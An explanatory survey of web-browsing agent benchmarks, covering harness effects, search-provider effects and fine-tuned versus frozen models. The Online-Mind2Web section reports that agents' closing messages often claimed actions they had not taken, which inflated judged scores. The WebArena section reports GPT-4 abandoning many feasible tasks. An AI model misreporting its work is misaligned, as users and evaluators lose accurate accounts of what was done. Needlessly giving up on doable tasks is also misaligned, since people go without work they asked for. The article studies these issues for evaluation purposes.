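# Web-browsing agent benchmarks and the comparison of frozen large models with fine-tuned open models

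## What browsing agents are and what is being compared

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages or operates a browser in a loop until it gives an answer or ends the task. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known right outcomes, and report the share that each agent gets right. Some benchmarks, such as BrowseComp, test whether an agent can find facts that take long searches to uncover. Others, such as WebArena, test whether it can complete tasks on a working copy of a shopping site, a forum or a code-hosting site.

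Much of the interest in these scores comes from a recurring claim that a small model trained for the job can keep up with much larger ones. *ABSeeker* (2026), for instance, reports 55.3% on BrowseComp for a search agent with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model) and describes it as competitive with substantially larger search agents. The meaning of such a claim depends on exactly what was compared, which is easy to get wrong.

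### How a search agent works

The model in a search agent accesses the web indirectly, by writing requests in an agreed format. A program around the model finds these requests in its text output, carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. The agent usually has two tools. A search tool takes a query and returns a short list of pages with snippets, and a visit tool takes an address and returns the page or a summary of it. *EG-GRPO* (2026) also requires the model to state a goal for each visit, and its visit tool returns only a summary.

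In an invented example, a model must identify a bridge engineer who was born in a port town, ran a school for surveyors and published a book of songs. The model writes a line of reasoning and then a query, such as "bridge engineer founded surveying school". One of the ten results mentions a plausible man, so the model requests that page and finds that he grew up far inland. It rules him out and tries the more unusual clue, searching for "engineer songbook surveyors". This search returns a new name. The model opens two pages to check the birthplace and the school, then writes its answer between the markers that signal the program to stop.

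Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write this loop compactly. At step $t$ a model with weights $\theta$ produces a thought $\tau_t$ and an action $a_t$ from the history so far:

$$(\tau_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_1 = q, \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, \tau_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The history $h$ starts as the question $q$, and each step adds the thought, the action and the tool's output $o_t$. The full record of one attempt is called its trajectory. In the six agents that Liu and Zhu tested, search snippets made up 66–85% of the history.

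Real trajectories in that study were long, with a median of 14 to 33 searches per question, depending on the agent, but only one to three page visits. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the agent had to name an author from six biographical clues that no single page contained. It made 35 searches and 47 page visits. After using the common clues to rule out more than twenty candidates, it switched to the rarest clue, guessed that an interview would mention it, and found the author that way.

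### How a site-operating agent works

An agent that operates websites works in a loop. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026), the model receives the goal, the current address, its previous action, a screenshot and an accessibility tree. The tree is a text outline of the page that gives every button, link and field an identifier. The model replies with one command, such as clicking the element with a given identifier or typing text into a given field. The browser executes the command, the page changes, and the model receives a new outline.

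One task was to order three laptops with particular software on an enterprise platform. The successful agent went to the hardware store, opened the laptop's page, filled in the configuration and quantity, and placed the order in five actions. A weaker agent found the same page but spent fifteen actions cycling through the options and never placed an order. The grader for a task like this has to check what happened on the site, because the agent may not return an answer.

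### What a score belongs to

The harness is everything around the model in these episodes: the prompt, the tools, the page format, the step limit, and the rules for trimming a history that gets too long. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model together with its harness. It divides the harness's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the control loop, executing actions, storing state, and verifying or restraining what the agent does.

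Harnesses differ in the limits they set and in what happens when a model reaches them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) allows 250 steps and 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model that exceeds either limit gets a prompt that forces a final answer. Liu and Zhu allow 128 turns and 150 minutes, and a run that reaches either limit without an answer counts as a failure. A model that has a good guess but hasn't submitted it when it reaches the limit can therefore score in the *LiveBrowseComp* harness but not in Liu and Zhu's.

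The prompt alone can greatly change a model's score. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.478 for Seed-OSS-36B on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. With the benchmark's default system prompt, the same model scored around 0.08. For site agents, Guo and colleagues collected WebArena results for GPT-4o ranging from 13.1% with almost no harness to 54.6% with the best one. Those figures come from separate papers that differ in many ways, so the spread can't be attributed to one design choice.

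Web access is the remaining ingredient. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that learned to search in a stored snapshot of the web and then faced a live search engine at test time, which is a different environment for the same weights. Liu and Zhu's results suggest how much can hang on this. On the fixed documents of BrowseComp-Plus, the search specialist Tongyi DeepResearch scored 52.2%, a little behind the general-purpose Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 55.2%. On the live web, in the same harness, the specialist led by 42.5% to 30.5%. (The live test used a sample of 200 questions, so the search engine was not the only thing that changed.)

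The shared harness also put Tongyi DeepResearch at a disadvantage. The model sends its search queries as a list, but the harness accepted only a single string, so about one in nine of its intended searches never reached the search tool.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice among sensible harnesses matters, and most of the evidence comes from coding agents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice among models of comparable strength. In one of their examples, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a coding benchmark when run in the same harness, but changing the harness raised the score of one of them by 9.5 points. In contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the model explained 2.7% of the variance in success and the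 harness 0.3%, across three models, three harnesses and 642 coding tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, though the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

These findings are compatible if swapping one competent harness for another usually changes a model's score little, but a bad fit between model and harness can lower it a lot. I read the Seed-OSS and Tongyi cases this way. This matters for claims about small models, because a team that tests rival models in the harness its own model was trained in may be lowering the rivals' scores through a bad fit.

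### Frozen models and fine-tuned models

One of the two ways to get a capable browsing agent is to take a large model as released and steer it only through the prompt and the harness. Such a model is called frozen because, in the notation above, $\theta$ stays fixed and only what goes into $h_t$ changes. The term means only that the tester did not train the model further. Guo and colleagues note that developers increasingly train planning and tool use into the weights, so a frozen model may have had plenty of training as an agent before its release.

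The other way is to change $\theta$ by fine-tuning a smaller open-weight model for browsing. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and train them further. The starting model is called the backbone.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on recorded trajectories of good behaviour, adjusting its weights so that each recorded thought and action becomes more probable given the history before it. Lù and Reddy compute the training loss only on the model's own output, so the student learns what to do with a page but is not trained to predict the page's text.

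When the recordings come from a stronger model, the procedure is called distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the smaller one as student. Lù and Reddy had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 synthetic tasks, then trained a 9-billion-parameter student on the 2,322 attempts that a judge model rated successful. An earlier student scored 36.2% on WebArena after training on Gemini 3 Pro's attempts, but only 24.9% after training on those of the weaker Gemini 3 Flash.

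In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself instead of learning from recordings. It receives a reward when it succeeds, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A single reward at the end gives little information about which of thirty searches helped, so methods such as the one in *EG-GRPO* try to assign credit step by step. Teams often combine SFT and RL. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) first uses SFT to make the model's commands reliably well-formed, then uses RL to improve its browsing over many steps.

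Both approaches, and the comparison between them, go back to the earliest browsing agents. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations in a text-only browser. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) built a simulated store with 1.18 million products, where the best trained agent completed 29% of purchases correctly, against 59% for human experts. Later that year, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop of thoughts, actions and observations that most agents still use. Its frozen model, PaLM-540B, beat the trained WebShop agents by 10 points after seeing one or two worked examples. On a question-answering test in the same paper, though, a fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat the prompted 540-billion-parameter one. The benchmarks WebArena and BrowseComp followed in 2023 and 2025.

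### Why people compare them, and what a comparison can answer

Lù and Reddy list three practical drawbacks of relying on the strongest closed models: access is expensive, user data goes to another company's servers, and nobody outside that company can run the model locally. A 9-billion-parameter model that did the same work would remove all three. People also use comparisons of frozen large models with fine-tuned open ones to estimate how far open models trail closed ones, but this is harder because some open models are also large. All six of Liu and Zhu's agents have open weights. The three largest scored 68.6–74.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, and the three mid-sized ones scored 38.0–55.2%. Liu and Zhu used the large ones through their providers' paid interfaces, as they would have used a closed model.

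A comparison can answer at least three questions: which system to use today, whether a training method works, and whether model size matters. Each question needs its own control. Lù and Reddy's WebArena results, all from one harness and one set of 381 test tasks, include data relevant to all three.

| Model | Success as released (%) | Success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 53.8 | not trained |
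| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | not trained |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.1 | 9.2 |

Someone choosing a system to use today wants the complete package that works best on their own kind of task, at a price and speed they can accept. The components inside the packages don't need to match, so each model should run in the harness that suits it, but every package should get the same tasks under the same conditions of web access. Zhang and colleagues hold that a score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. In the table, the closed model scores more than 12 points higher than the best fine-tuned one, but this comparison leaves out cost and privacy. The result can also go out of date quickly, because the next release on either side can reverse it.

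A test of whether a training method works should compare the fine-tuned model with its own backbone, not with a large frozen model. Both should run in the same harness with the same web access, so that only the weights differ. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 31.0% before fine-tuning and 41.5% after, a gain of 10.5 points.

Size is the hardest of the three, because comparing it requires models of different sizes with the same training. It also requires a definition of size, since some models use only part of their weights, the active parameters, for each token. In both columns of Qwen models, the bigger one does better each time. The headline comparison changes both size and training, and the trained 9-billion-parameter model ties the untrained 27-billion one at 41.5%. On this benchmark, the training was worth about as much as tripling the parameters. But nobody trained the 27-billion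 model, and Lù and Reddy leave open whether it would gain as well, so the tie doesn't show that size stopped mattering. On a harder set of enterprise tasks with longer chains of steps, the untrained 27-billion model solved 18.9% and the trained 9-billion one 9.7%.

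## Benchmarks that ask questions answerable only by searching the live web

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025 to test search agents. Each question has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. The agent searches the open web for the answer, and a language model acting as judge compares its final answer with the reference answer. Many later benchmarks copy this design or change one part of it.

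### Writing a question backwards

OpenAI's question writers started with a known fact as the answer, picked several of its characteristics that many other things share, and combined them into one question, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*. The answer had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change.

Suppose a writer knows a 1970s documentary called *The Salt Ferry* (an invented film). The writer makes the title the answer, collects facts about the film, and asks, "Which 1970s documentary, filmed in a village that now lies under a reservoir, had a director who once worked as a dentist and a composer who later wrote the theme for a children's television series?" Asking who directed the film would make a poor test, because a search for the title would return the director's name.

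Anyone who has the title can check it in a few minutes by looking up the village, the director and the composer. Finding the title is much harder. Say the decade produced 20,000 documentaries, and the three clues fit one in 100, one in 50 and one in 40 of them. Each clue alone leaves between 200 and 500 films, and search engines don't sort films by their directors' former jobs. If the clues are independent, the expected number of other films that fit all three by chance is about

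$$20{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{100} \times \tfrac{1}{50} \times \tfrac{1}{40} = 0.1$$

so the answer is probably unique.

To make sure each question was hard, the writers then checked that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), the reasoning model o1 and an early version of OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, all failed to answer it. They also checked that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for any of five different Google searches. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes.

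The method's weak point is that writers know their answer fits the clues but can't easily rule out other answers that fit them too. OpenAI encouraged its writers to choose topics they knew well, and it cut the set from 1,287 questions to 1,266 after finding ambiguous or wrong reference answers, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. For *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese counterpart, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) searched for second answers more systematically. They had several AI agents attempt 404 candidate questions, and people then checked whether any answer that differed from the reference also met all the clues. They rejected 115 questions as ambiguous. That rate may not apply to BrowseComp, but it suggests that careful writers can miss many valid alternatives.

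### The human trial and the first scores

OpenAI asked trainers who had not written the questions to try them without AI assistance, for up to two hours each. The trainers attempted 1,255 questions and reached an answer to 29.2% of them. They abandoned the other 70.8%, according to *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*, a summary from an online AI course site. Of the answers they reached, 86.4% matched the official answer, which is about a quarter of all attempts.

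Most of the first models tested on BrowseComp did poorly. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it, and o1, which had no web access, scored 9.9%. Deep Research scored 51.5%. GPT-4o and o1 scored low partly because the question writers had kept only questions that both models failed. Deep Research had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it for this kind of task, so these first results already compared a specialized model with general ones.

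Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a public implementation of the test, reports 2.5% for GPT-4o with browsing on the first 276 questions and 10% for o1 on the first 100, close to the original figures.

The o1 result also shows that a model can answer some of these questions without searching, by recalling facts and reasoning from them. This matters when comparing a large model with a small one, because the large model has probably memorized more facts, and a score doesn't separate memory from browsing. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) tried to filter such questions out of *HyperBrowseComp*, a newer benchmark in 13 languages. They gave 500 candidate questions to seven models without internet access, and 121 were answered correctly by at least one model. They removed the 77 that either two or more models got right, or only one model got right but was unlikely to have guessed.

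### The effect of more attempts

OpenAI also let Deep Research try each question up to 64 times. If attempt $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ with a stated confidence $c_i$, there are several ways to choose a final answer. Alicia Shapiro, in *OpenAI's BrowseComp Tests AI Browsing Skills on Hard-to-Find Questions*, describes the three that OpenAI compared:

$$\hat a_{\text{majority}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

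$$\hat a_{\text{weighted}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

$$\hat a_{\text{best-of-}N} = a_j, \quad j = \arg\max_i c_i$$

Majority voting takes the most frequent answer. Weighted voting counts each answer in proportion to its confidence, and best-of-N takes the answer with the highest confidence. Best-of-N worked best and raised accuracy by up to 25%.

Best-of-N can work even though Deep Research was often confident in wrong answers, because it 
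depends only on how the confidence values rank the attempts. For example, a model that states 95% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong is badly overconfident, but picking its most confident answer would work whenever at least one attempt is right.

Deep Research failed 14% of the questions on every attempt. When OpenAI gave it the answers to these questions, it could usually find supporting evidence, so most of the questions were solvable and the hard part was knowing what to search for.

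### How close BrowseComp is to its ceiling

Scores have since risen above 90% for both closed and open-weight models. The table gives single-agent results. The ChatGPT agent score comes from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, and the two early-2026 scores come from Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard. Among the later scores, Claude Mythos 5's comes from R&D World (2026), those for OpenAI's newest models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for the Kimi models come from LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* tracker. Developers reported the 2026 scores themselves.

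| Date | System | Weights | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Deep Research | closed | 51.5 |
| by November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | closed | 68.9 |
| by May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 83.4 |
| by May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | closed | 84.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | closed | 88.0 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 90.4 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | open | 91.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | closed | 91.5 |
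| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 92.1 |

The top open models are large. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 700 times as many as the 4-billion-parameter *ABSeeker*.

A model that scores 92.1% misses about 100 of the 1,266 questions. Some of those may have wrong or ambiguous reference answers, so the highest achievable score is probably below 100%, though nobody knows by how much. It is at least 93.3%, which Claude Mythos 5 reached when several copies worked together. Leaked answers may also have raised some scores. For example, Shapiro's article prints three questions with their answers where a search agent could find them.

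The order of the leading models now means little. The top six single-agent scores, including 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 91.9% for Meituan's LongCat-2.5, are within 1.7 points of each other, and the developers used different set-ups. Moonshot allowed Kimi K3.1 Pro 500 steps and condensed the history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, while Meituan allowed 1,024 rounds and added a module that verifies answers. Such differences can change a score by more than the gaps between these models. GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model, scored 52.0% without context management (rules for shortening or clearing the history) and 67.5% with it.

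Small models still score well below the maximum on BrowseComp. LLM Reference lists two 35-billion-parameter models from November 2026, Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B and Apex-35B, at 67.6% and 69.4%. BrowseComp can therefore still show whether training improves a small model, even though it barely separates the leading models.

### Questions in other languages

Translating BrowseComp, which is in English, would not give a good test in another language. Zhou and colleagues point out that English searches often go through sites such as Wikipedia and IMDb, which have no close equivalent on the Chinese web, and that a translated question can often be answered with an easy keyword search. Their ten writers therefore wrote the questions in Chinese and tried each one on Baidu, Bing and Google, with three keyword combinations on each. Other writers then had ten minutes to find the answer with a search engine,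 and the team dropped the 76 questions that were too easy.

The final set has 289 questions. Deep Research led the first round with 42.9%, and by November 2025 GPT-5 had reached 65%, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation (Chinese) on BrowseComp-ZH*. In an early result, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% from memory alone but only 7.6% with web search, which suggests that poor search results can cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise get right.

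*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 300 Korean questions built with native speakers. GPT-5.5 scored 45.67% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.00%, far below their BrowseComp scores. The Korean test allowed only ten searches per question, so the drop can't be attributed to language alone. The two models were one point apart on BrowseComp, where each ran in its own developer's set-up, but almost 16 points apart on the Korean questions, where both had the same search tool and limit. Models with similar BrowseComp scores can therefore perform very differently under other conditions.

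Lee and colleagues also had an AI agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, work backwards from Korean web pages to write questions. They kept a question only if two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both failed to answer it. They kept 100 of the 268 candidates, and GPT-5.5 solved 26% of those. Most of the others were rejected because a search returned the answer directly.

### Images, video and maps

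A picture makes a search question harder only if the agent has to look at it closely. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, MMSearch, because an agent could run a reverse image search and then continue with text alone. For example, a reverse image search on a photograph of a statue might return the statue's name, and the agent could then finish with an ordinary text search.

*BrowseComp-V³* (2026) sorts its questions into levels by how much visual work they involve. At the lowest level, the agent connects text with one region of an image. Harder questions require combining several regions, and the hardest require reasoning across several images. Experts also checked a list of sub-goals for each question, so a grader can see how far a failed attempt got. The original BrowseComp gives every failed attempt a zero, even one that missed only the last step.

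Aji and colleagues combine languages and media in their 423 questions, and about 64% of the questions need something other than text. One German question starts from a YouTube video of a truck-driving game. The agent has to find when the player comments on a speed-limit sign, locate the real street, identify a bank a few metres away, and look up a figure in the bank's pay report for 2010.

The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 31.68% right. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, got 19.15% with its built-in search and a limit of 25 steps. On a sample of 30 questions, native speakers solved 15 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 13, but only eight questions were solved by both. Difficulty for people is thus a poor guide to difficulty for models, so a human trial like OpenAI's gives only limited evidence of how hard a benchmark is for an agent.

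### Long lists instead of single facts

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a common kind of search that takes tedious work rather than cleverness. The agent must collect facts about many items at once, as someone might when comparing every university course in a field. The benchmark has 100 tasks in English and 100 in Chinese, and the agent returns a table (*WideSeek-R1*, 2026). When it came out in August 2025, most systems completed close to 0% of the tasks, and the best completed 5%.

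Such low figures come partly from the scoring rule, which counts a table as a success only if all of it is right. An agent that gets each cell right 98% of the time, independently, would complete a table of 100 cells only about 13% of the time, since $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. For this reason, *WideSearch* also reports $F_1$ scores, which give partial credit. They combine precision $P$, the share of returned items that are right, with recall $R$, the share of right items that the agent returned:

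$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 20 companies meet a set of conditions and an agent returns 25 names, 18 of which are correct, then its precision is $P = 18/25 = 0.72$, its recall is $R = 18/20 = 0.90$, and its $F_1$ score is $0.80$.

*DeepSearchQA* (2026) applies this kind of test to exhaustive lists, such as all clinical trials of mRNA vaccines that began in a given year. The agent has to gather entries from scattered sources, recognise when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when to stop, even though it can't look up whether the list is complete. In BrowseComp, by contrast, an agent can stop once one candidate fits every clue.

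The newest models do well on such lists. A copy of Kimi K3's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reports an $F_1$ score of 95.0 on *DeepSearchQA*. $F_1$ gives partial credit, so the score doesn't show how many lists were perfect.

*DeepWideSearch* (2025) requires an agent to work out through several steps which items belong in a table and then fill in the table. Leading agents had an average success rate of 2.39% in October 2025.

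### Misleading search results

Inverted questions are hard because the right page is difficult to find. *SealQA* (2025) instead contains questions for which a search easily returns pages, but those pages may conflict, contain errors or be irrelevant. Its two main sets are Seal-0, chosen to be too hard for the strongest models of the time, and the broader Seal-Hard. A third set, LongSeal, tests whether a model can identify the relevant document among many distractors.

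Extra computation often brought no reliable gain on *SealQA*, unlike on BrowseComp, likely because the same misleading pages come up in every attempt and lead to the same mistakes. Voting across attempts works well only when the correct attempts agree and the incorrect ones give different answers. Aigazine reported that the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking later reached 56.3% on Seal-0.

### What a live-web score measures

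A live-web benchmark tests the complete agent under the conditions people would use it in. The agent has to deal with a real search engine, badly indexed pages and sites that don't load, and it gets credit only for a correct final answer. The score is therefore useful to someone choosing a research tool, but it depends on both the model and the search service.

A test by Parallel, a company that sells web search to AI developers, shows how large this effect can be. It ran GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp in one harness with different search services and a limit of 25 tool calls. According to Steel.dev, the model scored 53% with Parallel's own service, 42% with Tavily's and 40% with Exa's. Parallel had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Aji and colleagues, who sell no search service, also found large differences when they replaced three models' built-in search with Exa:

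| Model | Built-in search (%) | Exa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.68 | 22.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.53 | 18.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.15 | 26.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came last with built-in search and first with Exa. Aji and colleagues think the Gemini models are closely adapted to Google's own services, including YouTube. In their benchmark, 39% of the questions involve video. Whatever the cause, changing the search provider can reverse the ranking of two models on the live web.

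The web also changes between tests. Although OpenAI chose answers that should stay the same, the pages that support the clues can disappear, move behind a login or drop in the search rankings. New pages can make a question easier, especially if they discuss the benchmark itself. Some of the rise in scores between April 2025 and October 2026 could therefore reflect changes in the web, even though the questions are the same. Testing both models in the same week with the same search service removes much of the problem, but nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions. Chen, Ma and colleagues built *BrowseComp-Plus* with a fixed set of documents to avoid this problem.

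Finally, inverted questions are unlike most of what people ask. OpenAI compared BrowseComp to programming competitions, which test coding ability but leave out much of a programmer's job. Few people know a film's reservoir, its director's first career and its composer's later work without knowing its title. A more typical user might ask which of several treatments suits a relative, leave out many of the relevant facts and need a balanced explanation instead of a name. An agent can score 92% on BrowseComp without having to ask what the user meant, weigh two reasonable answers or say that the web doesn't settle the question.

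## Benchmarks that ask agents to operate websites

A benchmark can test agents on a private copy of a website or on the public web. With a private copy, researchers can reset the site between attempts and use a program to check the result. Public sites are real, but they change without notice and often have defenses against bots, and a person or a judge model usually has to decide whether the agent succeeded.

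### Private copies that a program can check

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides six applications: an online shop, the shop's management system, a forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The applications hold data sampled from real sites and run in containers, software packages that a script can reset. Annotators wrote 241 fill-in-the-blank task templates, which gave 812 tasks.

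One task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to open the forum, find the New York section, start a post, write the question and submit it. A short program then checks the latest post, regardless of the route the agent took. The agent passes if the post's address contains "/f/nyc" and the text on the page contains "a car in NYC". An agent that writes the question but doesn't submit it fails, because the forum has no new post.

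This kind of check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it covers only what its author thought of. It would reject a post that asked "Do I need to own a car in New York?" and accept one that announced "Nobody needs a car in NYC." For tasks that ask for information, WebArena's grader compares the agent's answer with a reference. Where answers could take many forms, it uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same.

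Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to say so. The first version of the prompt told models to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, the best result at release.

Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 WebArena tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites that figure as a sign that many of the tasks can't be done. But half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, giving part of an answer or leaving a step out, so their failure rate overstates how many tasks can't be done. *WebATLAS* uses WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks, so "WebArena" in a score table can refer to different sets of tasks.

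*VisualWebArena* (2024) extends the approach to 910 tasks that depend on images. *WorkArena* (2024) uses real software instead of copies. It runs on private instances of ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for jobs such as ordering equipment, and generates 19,912 tasks from 33 types. The testers control the data, so a program can still check the result. For a catalogue order, the program checks that the order contains the right items with the right specifications, according to *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025). The original tasks are trivial for people, and *WorkArena++* (2024) adds 682 harder ones that combine several steps.

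WebArena's copies of websites keep their state from one task to the next, so an agent that deletes the wrong review in one task can spoil a later task that depends on that review. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) starts a fresh container for every task. Its 300 tasks, each with its own template, run on 20 applications that resemble services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb.

### A common interface, and who may train on what

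Each of these benchmarks came with its own code, which made it hard to run one agent on all of them. BrowserGym, which first appeared alongside WorkArena, solves this with a common interface. It presents pages in the same formats for every benchmark and carries out the agent's commands (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*). If a click fails, the agent receives the error message and can try something else. The interface supports six benchmarks, each with a recommended set of actions and a step limit, which is 30 for WebArena and 50 for the harder levels of WorkArena.

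BrowserGym standardises only part of the harness, because each agent's developer still decides how to turn a page into a prompt. That choice can affect small models most. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues note that an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens, while projects that fine-tune open models often have room for only about 8,000. Two models using the same interface can therefore receive very different amounts of the page.

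The WebArena-Pro results show that testing models in a shared harness can hide differences between them. In GenericAgent, a simple agent built on BrowserGym, the open-weight Gemma4 31B and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 30.3%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.0% in OpenCode, a harness designed for coding agents. The two Gemini runs handled audio and video differently, but the gap between them was wider on tasks without either, at 26.2% against 47.5%. Kerboua and colleagues warn that their comparisons generally can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

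BrowserGym also supplies a default split of each benchmark into training and test tasks. The split determines which tasks developers may use to fine-tune a model, which should then be judged only on the rest, though a frozen model doesn't need a split. Lù and Reddy, for example, test on 381 of WebArena's 812 tasks.

WebArena must be split carefully into training and test tasks because each template produces 3.3 tasks on average. A random split could put "Fork metaseq" (make a personal copy of a code project called metaseq) in training and "Fork all repos from Facebook", which comes from the same template, in the test. The leak would be partial, since tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-4 solved every variant of only four out of 61 templates.

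Even when the training and test sets share no task templates, they use the same six applications. A model trained on WebArena's sites, such as Lù and Reddy's 9-billion-parameter model, has learned where their buttons are. Its lead over a frozen model could come partly from that familiarity, which would be useful to a company that wants an agent for its own internal site but much less useful to anyone else.

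### The 90% scores that did not hold up

Live-site tests send agents to many websites. *WebVoyager* (2024), the most widely used early one, set tasks on 15 popular sites and used GPT-4V to judge the results. Its own agent had a success rate of 59.1%. By early 2025, the developers of two newer agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, reported success rates close to 90%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that the benchmark was too easy and built a harder one, Online-Mind2Web. They started from Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% of the 650 tasks they sampled no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They discarded some tasks, rewrote others and added new ones, ending with 300 tasks on 136 sites. At least two people graded every attempt.

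| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web (%) |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 |

Browser Use scored about 60 points lower than it had on WebVoyager, and Operator scored almost 30 points lower. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did slightly better than three of its successors.

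Many WebVoyager tasks don't require operating a website. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. A language model had generated many of the WebVoyager tasks, and these tended to be simple.

The automatic judge probably inflated the scores too, because it read the agent's closing message, which often described things the agent hadn't done. With GPT-4o as the judge, WebVoyager's method agreed with human graders on 73.9% of the Online-Mind2Web attempts, compared with 85.3% in the original WebVoyager paper.

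Score inflation explains only part of the drop. Xue and colleagues gave each agent a starting address and told it not to use Google, to test navigation, but an agent that finds a legitimate answer through a search engine has still helped its user. The new tasks were also longer. Operator solved 83.1% or more of the easy ones, which take a person at most five steps, and did much worse on the rest. Most of its errors (57.7%) involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

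Programmatic checks are not always more accurate than a judge, either. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures for a set of WebArena attempts by Claude 3.7. Human reviewers accepted 55.1% of the attempts, but only 30.8% passed the benchmark's own rules. Rules like the one for the New York post can evidently reject many successful attempts.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran agents on Online-Mind2Web and showed how much the choice of harness can affect cost. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in the Browser Use harness at a cost of $1,577, and 36.7% in SeeAct at a cost of $246. The best of the 22 runs, by GPT-5 in SeeAct, scored 42.3% and cost $171. These scores aren't directly comparable with Operator's, because Xue and colleagues replace tasks that stop working.

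### Long errands and final clicks

Online-Mind2Web excludes sites with strong bot protection, and each of its tasks stays on one site. The 200 tasks in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) each span several live sites, and many are based on browsing histories collected from 248 people. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with an official game date for each, travel between them, places to stay and local food. A judge model checks each task against a list of about six requirements.

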